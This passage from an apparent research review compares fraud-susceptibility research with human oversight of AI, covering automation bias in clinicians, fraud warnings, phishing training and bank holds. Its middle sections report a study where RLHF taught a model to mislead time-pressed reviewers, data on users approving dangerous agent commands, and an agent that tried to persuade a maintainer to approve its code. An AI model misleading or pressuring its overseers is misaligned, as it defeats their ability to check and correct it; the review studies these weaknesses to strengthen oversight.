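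*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger drop. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The very experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. They were more than twice as likely to override a wrong suggestion, but still got most of those mammograms wrong. The run of correct suggestions at the start resembles the way a romance scammer builds trust before asking for money. However, every radiologist saw that run, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it contributed to their errors.

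### How much experience helps

Other studies also found that wrong advice harms beginners' accuracy more. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' accuracy by 4.3%. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used a measure on which values above 1 mean the AI led clinicians towards wrong diagnoses. Medical students scored 1.4, and clinicians with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9.

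Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as experts were no harder to persuade, which seems to conflict with these results. But their participants were mostly students rating their own grasp of physics or probability. Years spent on the same task probably predict resistance to persuasion better than self-rated expertise does.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper contrast between experts and the public. In the study, 623 lay people tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when the AI gave only its prediction and confidence, and by 21.1 points when a language model explained the prediction in fluent prose. Wrong advice barely changed the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task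 of naming a skin disease from a photograph.

Based on this study, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a "firewall." Orson Xu, who led the research, suggests that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person treats the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

That may be right, but the physicians' resilience could partly reflect how hard the task was. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would look unaffected.

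Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students were more likely than the physicians to be "deferential", the researchers' term for people who were right only when the AI was right. However, a student who knows less would also fail more of the cases where the AI was wrong if working without help, so the label partly reflects ability.

Even experienced people may defer more to an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. The 153 physicians were spread over eight versions of the experiment, so that difference is about four people. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy.

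### Borrowed authority

A fraudster can appear to have authority by claiming to work for a bank or a government agency, and an AI system can do so by citing medical sources, whether or not they support its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how such citations affect doctors.

Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

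| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept their own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

The physicians were good at resisting wrong answers unless the answers looked well supported. Relying on citations was reasonable on average, since the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians thought a citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. Similarly, most people who say they are calling from a bank are telling the truth, which is why the claim is useful to a fraudster.

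The match with fraud is imperfect, though. Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so the physicians were responding to apparent evidence rather than a prestigious name. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing the AI's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing might have rated its citations more generously, so the citations may not account for all of the persuasion. The result on resisting wrong answers is based on only 48 decisions.

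This experiment also shows how an overall error rate can hide the problem. In 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%, the physicians abandoned a correct answer when the AI was wrong. But they had only 48 opportunities to make that mistake, and they made it in 35% of them.

The same caution applies to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. Adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. This low rate is good news for patients if the tool performs as well in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the pathologists were good at resisting wrong advice, because the total includes all the cases in which the AI was right.

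People don't always reject a recommendation they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues found the same gap between trust and reliance.

### Reviewers with a time limit

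Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when hurried reviewers check a model that has learned to win approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a model on people's ratings. Developers typically train a second model to imitate the ratings and use its scores as the reward.

The researchers hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, to check answers about long passages. They saw the AI's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. Another 10 people, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had 10 minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Each group checked outputs from two versions of a small model, one from before the extra training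 and one from after, without knowing which was which.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of answers to similar questions, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because the students tended to rely on a few simple tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
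|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate, before and after | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

The training barely improved the model's correctness. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, the first two rows imply that almost all of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. The reviewers had therefore become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones (lower discrimination, in signal detection terms), as well as more lenient. With the task-specific reward, they made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

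Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. As in the chatbot experiment by Williams and colleagues, the reward alone was enough.

The study is weaker evidence about the effect of hurry. Every reviewer had a time limit, so we can't tell how many mistakes more time would have prevented. More time probably would have helped with the reading questions, because the correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a limit. The models were also small and are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

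### Approving an agent's requests

A fraud victim usually deals with a stranger, whereas an overseer may deal every day with a system that is nearly always right. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who approves them all without reading is right 99.9% of the time, so experience gives programmers little reason to keep reading the requests.

The best published data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could ask for permission before running each command. Users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions when they were new to it, and in more than 40% by the time they had reached 750 sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around 10 times. (A turn is one stretch of work by the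 agent.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise, watching the work and stepping in when necessary instead of approving every step. This is plausible, but people also have more chances to interrupt an agent that doesn't stop for approval. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A rise in interruptions therefore doesn't show that users catch more dangerous actions. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

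Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks, where mistakes are likely to be hardest to spot. Anthropic looked at tasks that its business customers and other developers gave to agents, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to examine some of what they are asked to approve. But they may have rejected plans because they preferred a different approach, not because they found anything dangerous.

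A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. At one point in each session, the text of an ordinary permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen at least 50 requests.

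The experiment's reported results include how often testers caught the dangerous command, but not how often they refused safe ones. As a rough estimate of the missing rate, we can use the 3% refusal rate from real users, most of whose requests were presumably safe. With H at 13.6% and F at 3%, d′ is about 0.8 and c is about +1.5. The testers could partly tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but their threshold for refusing anything was very high.

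A reviewer with the same discrimination and a neutral threshold would catch about 65% of the dangerous commands but also refuse about 35% of the safe ones. Greater caution alone would therefore stop more dangerous commands in this kind of review, but many safe ones would be refused too.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that repetition dulls attention, although the people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Most testers approved a clearly dangerous command even though the agent made no attempt to persuade them.

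### How overseers differ from fraud victims

Overseers have advantages that most fraud victims lack. Many have had training, they are accountable for their decisions, and they can consult records and colleagues. The evidence on how much each advantage helps is limited.

General training on AI did not prevent the errors in the Pakistani trial, but *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found that showing physicians an estimate of each recommendation's accuracy improved their scores. Wen and colleagues made their readers accountable by paying them $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, but the training still misled them. That $1.50 difference is a small incentive compared with the risk of losing a medical licence. None of these professionals was treating a real patient, so the results may exaggerate how readily they would accept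 wrong advice at work.

Overseers can often use records to check an AI's claims independently, which a person on the phone to a fraudster can rarely do. But records only help if overseers have the time and skill to use them. The students in the programming experiment could run the code, and still approved more wrong programs after the model's training. The physicians in Pakistan could also use their usual diagnostic resources. In many jobs, overseers don't find out for months whether a decision was right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback kept following an AI that was always wrong.

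We know least about isolation. Chanda and colleagues told the physicians in their trial not to consult colleagues or textbooks, which removed a protection that doctors normally have. None of these trials compared people working alone with people who could ask someone else. We shouldn't assume that access to colleagues would protect overseers, because a colleague can help only if the overseer thinks there is something to ask about. Victims of mail fraud who lived with other people reported as many frauds as those who lived alone.

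Overseers can also be too sceptical. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies. Ten described over-reliance or related biases, while others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing an AI make mistakes. The study of nurses cites research by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. How much people defer seems to vary with the profession and the task, so a single rate of automation bias for all professionals would mean little.

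The next table sets each predictor from fraud research beside its closest match in oversight.

| Fraud predictor | Matching condition in oversight | Direct evidence | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A few minutes for each review | Hurried reviewers approved more wrong outputs after training for approval | Moderate; no one varied the time limit |
| A claim to be official | Citations that seem to support a wrong answer | Physicians kept a correct answer 35% of the time, against 92% without apparent support | Moderate; few decisions and no random assignment |
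| Trust built up before the costly request | A long run of sound outputs | Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after 50 requests | Moderate; no persuasion involved |
| No way to verify the story | Outputs that are hard to check, with late or no feedback | Without feedback, an AI's bad record didn't make people warier | Moderate; mostly students |
| Secrecy and isolation | Reviewing alone | No direct comparison | Weak |
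| Never having heard of the particular scam | Little experience of the task | Wrong advice misled beginners more in several studies | Fairly strong for machine errors, unknown for deception |
| Cognitive decline | Rare among working overseers | Not tested | Very weak |

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent had tried to persuade a real software maintainer to approve its code. One case can't show how often such attempts would succeed.

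No published experiment seems to have tested working overseers of advanced AI while the AI tried to persuade them. The clinicians were professionals, but they were checking an adviser's mistakes. Anthropic's testers supervised an agent, but on someone else's project, and the agent didn't argue its case. The study by Wen and colleagues came closest to testing persuasion, but it used hired reviewers and models that are now far out of date. A better test would give both sound and bad requests to people who supervise AI agents for a living. It would also compare an agent that argues for its requests with one that only submits them, to separate the effect of persuasion from ordinary inattention.

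## Does teaching people to recognise manipulation protect them?

Banks, employers and consumer groups often teach people how deception works to protect them from it, and people who use or supervise AI could be taught in the same way. In experiments, a few minutes of teaching usually makes people harder to deceive for days or weeks. The effect then tends to fade unless the lesson is repeated, and the largest workplace trials found little or no benefit. Many researchers also tested people only on fraudulent messages, so we can't tell from their results whether people got better at telling fraudulent messages from genuine ones or just became more suspicious of all messages.

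### Warnings by telephone

*Forewarning* means telling people in advance about an attempt to persuade them, for example by telling them its topic or purpose (*Effective forewarning requires central route processing*). *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes an early test by the AARP Foundation in 2003. Volunteers phoned people whose names were on call sheets that the FBI had seized from fraudsters, and reached 119 of them. They warned a randomly chosen group about telemarketing fraud and asked the rest about television shows. Within five days, someone rang back with a fraudulent sales pitch, and those who had been warned were less susceptible to it.

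Scheibe and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in 2014, with 895 people whom US postal inspectors had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers warned one group about the scam it would later face, warned another about a different scam, and asked a third about television. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant rang and offered, for a $279 fee, to help them apply for a federal stimulus grant. The caller asked whether the person would accept a package containing information and an invoice, but didn't ask for bank details.

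Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* found that warning people about either the same scam or a different one made them less likely to accept the package without hesitation. The warning about the same scam also led more people to refuse outright. After the warning about a different scam, more people accepted the package but expressed doubts. A warning about one scam therefore gave only partial protection against another, because a doubtful person who takes the package is still in contact with the fraudster.

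The warning about the same scam worked after two weeks but not after four, while the warning about a different scam still had an effect after four. It is hard to see why the more relevant warning would fade faster. If the six combinations of warning and delay were equal in size, each had only about 150 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

These experiments recorded what people did when they didn't know anyone was testing them, which is a major strength. But nobody received an honest call for comparison, so the warnings may only have made people more cautious about all calls, without making them better at recognising fraudulent ones.

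Warning people through online banking is cheaper than phoning them one at a time, which takes a lot of labour. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord used its online banking site to warn customers over 40 to hang up if a caller asked for personal information or their login code. Jensen and colleagues compared fraud cases among customers over and under 40 in the six months before and after the message, and found no significant effect.

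That result deserves weight because it concerns real fraud rather than a mock call or quiz. About 60% of the 247 cases involved phone calls, the kind of fraud the message described. However, the comparison was not randomised, and 247 cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Some customers may never have read the message. Criminals often pretend to be the bank, so those who did read it may have been confused when the bank told them not to trust callers who said they were from the bank.

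### Short lessons about investment fraud

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested whether a short online lesson makes people more discerning. They used a representative panel of American adults, 1,976 of whom completed the first survey. One group watched a three-minute video about five tactics: promises of huge returns, false expertise, claims that many others have already invested, urgency, and gifts that create obligation. A second group read the same information, and a third got no lesson.

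Everyone then rated how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one honest one if they had the money. Three months later, half of the people who had received a lesson got it again in the other format as a reminder. Six months after the start, everyone rated four fraudulent offers and two honest ones. The table shows average interest in investing on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Fraudulent offers | Honest offers |
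|---|---|---|
| **Straight after the lesson** | | |
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Text | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Video | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| **Six months later** | | |
| No lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| One lesson, no reminder | 5.6–5.7 | 4.5–4.8 |
| Lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

People who had no lesson found the fraudulent offers slightly more attractive than the honest one. The text lesson cut interest in the fraudulent offers by 2.4 points and in the honest offer by 0.6. So the lesson made people a little more cautious about investing in general, but mostly it made them better at telling fraudulent offers from the honest one.

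Six months later, a single lesson had no measurable effect. People who had also received the reminder were still less interested in the fraudulent offers than people without a lesson, by about 0.55 points after adjustment for differences between the groups, or roughly a quarter of the original effect. They were no less interested in the honest offers, but they still preferred the fraudulent ones.

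The reminder may have helped because people learned the material twice or because they had seen it more recently. A group that got its only lesson at three months would have shown which mattered. The study also measured only what people said they would do, and someone who rates an imaginary offer 3 out of 10 could still respond to a persuasive salesman.

Among the third of participants with the lowest cognitive scores, the lesson and reminder had almost no effect at six months. People in this group who had only read the text rated the fraudulent offers about six percentage points less likely to lose them money than similar people without a lesson did. People with weaker cognition are somewhat more susceptible to fraud, so written lessons may be least useful to those who most need help. The video's effect didn't depend on cognition, but at six months the video alone wasn't helping anyone.

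A later study, *Ability to Detect Digital Risks*, is slightly more encouraging. It reports that a course made older adults better at identifying misinformation, whatever their risk of dementia. However, the clear benefit was in media education, and people who can recognise a false story won't necessarily refuse a fraudster.

### Games and role-play

Some researchers think people learn more from practising than from reading advice. *Inoculation* exposes people to a weakened form of manipulation and explains how it works, in the hope that they will resist the real thing. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a 15-minute mobile game based on this idea with 3,000 people in India. Players went through simulated scams and learned about tactics such as false authority, urgency and small requests that lead to larger ones. A second group watched videos and read safety tips for about 10 minutes,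 and a third played a simple game unrelated to fraud.

Participants took a test with five scams and five honest scenarios. Those who had played the scam game became better at identifying scams than either of the other groups, and 21 days later they still did better than before they played. Straight after the lessons, the scam-game players and the video watchers were also more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards, but this effect had gone by day 21. The game therefore seems to have improved players' ability to tell scams from honest offers for at least three weeks, with only a temporary increase in caution.

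However, the study design shows a follow-up only for people who had played the scam game or watched the videos. Without a follow-up of the third group, we can't tell how much of the lasting improvement came from having taken the test before. People also knew they had to look for scams when they took the test.

*Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested role-play as scam training with 144 Chinese adults aged 50 and over, more than half of them in their fifties. Everyone read the same material about scam tactics. One group then chatted with an AI model playing a scammer, and another tried to talk an AI model playing a victim out of falling for a scam. A third group read a scam conversation, and a fourth did nothing more.

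Participants then read scam conversations and picked out the tactics in each one from a list of six. People who had chatted with the scammer or helped the victim did better than those who had only read the material. The helpers also did better than people who had read a conversation containing all three tactics in the lesson, so taking an active part may have helped. The helpers scored higher on average than people who had chatted with the scammer, but that difference could be chance. If it is real, it may be partly because the helpers saw more of the tactics. All three came up in 90% of the helpers' conversations but in only 35% of conversations with the scammer, often because people lost interest and left.

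About a month later, 84 people returned and the groups no longer differed clearly. The role-play groups' scores had barely changed, so forgetting doesn't explain this. The scores of people who had only read the material had risen slightly, and with as few as 17 people in a group, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. Ticking every tactic lowered a person's score, so people couldn't score well through caution alone. But every conversation was a scam, so the test can't show whether people would recognise an honest one.

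After another course, older adults were more likely to check headlines. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults*, a review, describes a study by Moore and Hancock of 381 people aged 60 and over. Among people who took an online course, the chance of looking something up before judging a headline rose from 4% to 71%. Their accuracy at telling true headlines from false ones rose from 64% to 85%, while a comparison group's rose from 55% to 57%. The two groups started at different levels, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, checking is useful because it doesn't require the person to recognise a particular trick.

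### Phishing training at work

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial of this method with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American health system. Each employee received one fake email a month. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of lesson or, in the control group, an ordinary error page.

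The training reduced clicks by an average of 1.7 percentage points across the ten emails, with the control group clicking about 13.8% of the time and the trained groups about 12.1%. The choice of email made a much larger difference, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about a change to the holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

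This is the strongest evidence against routine phishing training, but it measures the effect of running the programme, not of studying the lessons. Only employees who clicked saw a lesson. More than half of them closed the page within 10 seconds, and they completed only 24% of the lessons.

Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had opened one but not finished. Those who finished may simply have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because employees who completed a static page of advice showed no such benefit. But an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish than a static page, so finishing one may also be a better sign of a careful person.

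The result fits with earlier research. Lain and colleagues, in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and offered half of them training if they clicked on a fake email. In the group offered training, 801 people clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the other group. A smaller study by Lain's team, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for future failures. The benefit may come from the reminder that phishing exists rather than from the advice. Rozema and Davis (2025) also found training ineffective, and clicks in their study rose from 7% to 15% as the emails became harder to recognise.

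*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that the share of employees who fell for fake emails dropped from 8.5% to about 4% during a year of continuous training. The researchers acknowledge that other influences may have contributed. Click rates vary so much between emails that using ones slightly easier to spot could produce a fall of that size. The lowest rate, 2.8%, was in August, when many employees may have been on holiday.

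Teaching people how to pay attention to messages may protect them better than teaching them rules for spotting phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Jensen, Dinger and colleagues that compared the first approach, called mindfulness training, with the second. Ten days after the training, the researchers sent a fake email asking for university login details. People who had received the mindfulness training were less likely to fall for it than either those who had learned the rules or those with no training.

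These workplace and university tests also can't show whether people got better at telling deceptive email from genuine email or just became more suspicious of all email. They are still a useful guide to training overseers, because the employees were busy and most of their email was genuine. However, an overseer may pay more attention than a nurse reading email between patients, since checking is the overseer's job.

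### Learning how an AI model is trained

General training on AI did not stop the physicians in Pakistan from following wrong recommendations. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a more specific lesson with 274 American adults. For about 15 minutes, 141 of them played a game as a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated example answers, and chose the replies that would earn the highest reward. The other 133 watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

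Each person then talked to one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. The second tried to get money by any means, for no particular cause. The third helped the person choose a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "featured".

The odds that the AI succeeded were 42% lower among people who had played the game than among those who had watched the video, although the true reduction could be from 4% to 65%. The agent whose only goal was to get money persuaded 32% of the people who had watched the video. If the overall reduction applied equally to that agent, it would have persuaded about 22% of the players. But nobody spent real money, and the researchers tested people straight after the lesson, with no follow-up.

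Players rated themselves higher on AI literacy than the other group did (55 against 51 out of 70), but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups and didn't predict who was persuaded either, so neither literacy nor trust explains the effect. The literacy result is consistent with the flood-barrier experiment, in which people who said they knew more about AI were, if anything, more likely to follow its advice.

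Forewarning may explain the protection, although the researchers didn't test this. The game included examples of manipulation, had players choose persuasive messages, and showed how models use emotional appeals and personal details. Players therefore met the agent soon after learning that AI can manipulate people. Testing a version of the game without this material would show whether knowing how models are trained helps by itself. If forewarning does explain the protection, it may fade within weeks.

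The game also seems to have made people less open to harmless requests. The AI was less successful in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, and Fan, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build a general resistance to persuasion.

There are also some signs that players were more discerning. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the other group did ($72 against $63) and less to the agent that just wanted money ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so they no longer compare randomly assigned groups. Players also rated the hotel agent as more truthful, although they were less likely to choose the hotels it promoted. On balance, the experiment is better evidence that players were more cautious than that they were more discerning.

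### How long the protection lasts

The table brings the main results together.

| Study | Outcome | Honest items in the test? | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARP Foundation | Response to a mock scam call | No | Less susceptible | Tested within 5 days |
| Scheibe and colleagues | Response to a mock scam call | No | Fewer accepted without hesitation | 2 weeks for the same scam, 4 for a different one |
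| Jensen and colleagues | Real fraud cases | No | None found | Cases counted for 6 months |
| Burke and colleagues | Stated interest in investing | Yes | Better discrimination, slightly more caution | Gone by 6 months; about a quarter left 3 months after a reminder |
| Roy and colleagues | Test with simulated scams | Yes | Better at identifying scams, temporarily more cautious | At least 21 days |
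| Deng and colleagues | Quiz on scam tactics | No | Better after active role-play | No clear difference after about a month |
| Moore and Hancock | Quiz on news headlines | Yes | 64% to 85% correct | Tested after the course |
| Jensen, Dinger and colleagues | Response to a fake email | No | Fewer fell for it after mindfulness training | Tested after 10 days |
| Lain and colleagues | Clicks on fake emails | No | No benefit, possible harm | 15-month trial |
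| Ho and colleagues | Clicks on fake emails | No | 1.7 points fewer clicks | 8-month trial |
| *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* | Unsafe responses to fake emails | No | 8.5% to about 4% | 12 months of repeated training |
| Fan, Ge and colleagues | Simulated payments and hotel choices | Yes, but each person saw only one scenario | 42% lower odds of persuasion, probably more caution | Tested straight afterwards |

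The benefits of a lesson are clearest in tests given within about a month. Ho and colleagues cite other research in which people's scores on security quizzes improved after training but fell back to their earlier level within four or five months. In one study, the improvement disappeared after a month. On this evidence, a yearly lesson would leave people with little protection for most of the year, and reminders every few months would make more sense.

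Training can also fail for reasons other than fading. Employees of the health system had to complete a longer security course every year, with quizzes and advice on phishing. Those who had completed it in the past 30 days clicked on fake emails about as often as those who had last completed it more than a year earlier. If the course had worked at first and then worn off, the recent group should have clicked less often.

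## Do warnings, delays and second checks protect people?

The effect of training tends to fade, and people have to remember the lesson when a fraudster calls. Another approach is to add *friction*, a delay or extra step between making a decision and carrying it out. For example, a bank clerk can ask what a withdrawal is for, or a firm can hold a payment for a few days.

The best evidence on these safeguards comes from American laws that let financial firms delay payments and contact a relative, and from a British rule that makes banks refund victims. Harm fell modestly after both, though there are other possible explanations. There is less direct evidence about AI. Labelling a message as AI-written seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is, and the case for pauses and second reviewers is mostly an analogy with banking.

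### Bank staff who ask questions

In a case AARP describes, a woman in her sixties asked a bank branch in Columbus, Ohio, for $15,000 in cash, saying she wanted to buy her husband a boat. She turned down a cheque or a transfer and couldn't give any details of the boat. The branch manager, India Pitts, took her into a private office, and after they had talked for about 20 minutes the woman began to tell the real story. Callers posing as a sheriff and a judge had threatened to arrest her for missing jury duty unless she fed the cash into a cryptocurrency machine. One of the callers was still waiting on the phone she had left in her car. She wasn't fully convinced that it was a scam until the police told her there was no warrant.

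Pitts had taken BankSafe, AARP's free online course for bank staff. It lasts about an hour and teaches them to notice warning signs, slow the customer down and ask questions. AARP and Virginia Tech tested the course over six months with 1,816 employees of 82 banks and credit unions. Employees who had not taken it served as a control group.

Employees who took the BankSafe course saved customers an average of $865 per employee, compared with $70 in the control group, according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019). They also reported more than four times as many suspected incidents. The fairer ratio for money saved is about 12, although AARP sometimes gives it as 16. The higher figure compares the groups' totals ($900,915 and $54,384), and the averages imply that the trained group was larger, with about 1,040 employees compared with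 780.

Even that ratio may depend on a few cases. AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* puts the average victim's loss at $25,000 to $120,000. At that size, the trained group's total represents 8 to 36 cases. If one more untrained employee had stopped a $120,000 theft, the ratio would have fallen from 12 to about 4.

More motivated employees or better-run branches may also have been more likely to take the course. Random assignment would rule this out, but AARP's descriptions of the pilot mention only a control group. AARP also had an interest in the result, and BankSafe's director co-wrote the evaluation.

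The published results don't include the number of legitimate withdrawals that staff questioned or delayed. Staff who questioned every customer over 60 would also save more money and report more incidents, so we can't tell whether the course made staff better at recognising exploitation or just quicker to suspect it.

In 70% of the cases that staff stopped, the suspected thief was a relative of the customer. Most of the course deals with thieves the victim knows, so the trial is weaker evidence about fraud by strangers, and weaker still about persuasion by AI.

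AARP now estimates that firms using BankSafe have saved customers $400 million. AARP calculated this figure without a control group, using self-reported account data and the average savings in the original trial, so it adds no new evidence that the course works.

### Holds and trusted contacts

A clerk's questions may not be enough if the customer insists on paying and privacy law stops the firm from calling the family. In 2016 the association of American state securities regulators adopted a model law to deal with this. By the end of 2020, thirty states had similar provisions, mostly covering brokers and investment advisers.

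These laws let firms call a *trusted contact*, usually a relative or friend, about a suspected scam. Firms can also hold a suspicious payment from an older customer's account for a maximum of 15 to 25 days while they investigate, and regulators can add another 10 days. The laws don't require firms to do either.

States adopted the provisions at different times, which let Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, compare changes in states that had adopted them with changes in states that had not. They tracked how many reports of elder financial exploitation financial firms sent to the US Treasury, using data on 3,139 counties from 2014 to 2020.

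Reports fell by 0.186 per county per month, or about 14% of the average of 1.3. The effect grew from about 9% of the average after one year to 23% after two, perhaps because firms needed time to train staff and collect the names of contacts.

Reports could have fallen without any fall in exploitation, because a call to a relative could clear up a suspicion before the firm filed anything. The researchers also looked at police records of financial crimes in which victims lost money, comparing victims aged 65 and over with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. Crimes against the older group fell by about 4% of the average after one year and 7% after two, with a larger drop for losses above $700. This suggests that exploitation fell, though by less than the Treasury reports did.

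States chose whether to adopt the provisions, so this isn't a randomised trial. But adoption was unrelated to earlier levels of exploitation or to the size of the older population, and trends were similar in adopting and non-adopting states beforehand.

The laws may have done more to stop theft by relatives than scams by strangers. Reports from banks, which mostly concern theft by family members and caregivers, fell, while reports from money-transfer firms, which mostly concern overseas scams, did not. But few money-transfer firms employ the brokers and advisers who gained the new powers, so this doesn't show that holds fail against strangers.

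It is also hard to say how much of the effect came from delays, because firms gained both powers at the same time. An Alabama official told the researchers that staff there resolve nine out of ten cases by reaching a trusted contact and use a hold only as a last resort.

The effect was stronger where older people had fewer social ties, measured by Facebook friendships and the number of religious congregations. But living with others didn't help victims of mail fraud. Company may help only when someone else hears about the payment. That would explain both results, because a call from the bank breaks the secrecy that fraudsters demand.

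Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary published by the university of two of the researchers, adds that misuse and complaints did not increase. But neither outcome measures how many legitimate payments firms delayed, and a three-week hold could cause someone to lose a house they were buying.

A trusted contact may be the person stealing from the customer. In a sample of 1,051 reports of exploitation, 36% involved a family member. The laws allow for this by letting firms decide not to call the contact. Unlike someone with power of attorney, the contact gains no control over the customer's money.

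### Checking the payee's name

In 2019 Britain's Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce a much lighter form of friction, called Confirmation of Payee. When a customer sets up a new payment, the bank checks whether the name they entered matches the name on the receiving account.

Confirmation of Payee had modest results. In *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the Payment Systems Regulator reported "some evidence" that the check had slowed the rise of some types of scam. The regulator said more definitely that fewer people were accidentally sending money to the wrong account. Fraudulent payments into accounts at firms without the check kept rising, which suggests that some criminals had moved their accounts to those firms. The regulator responded by extending the requirement to about 400 more firms.

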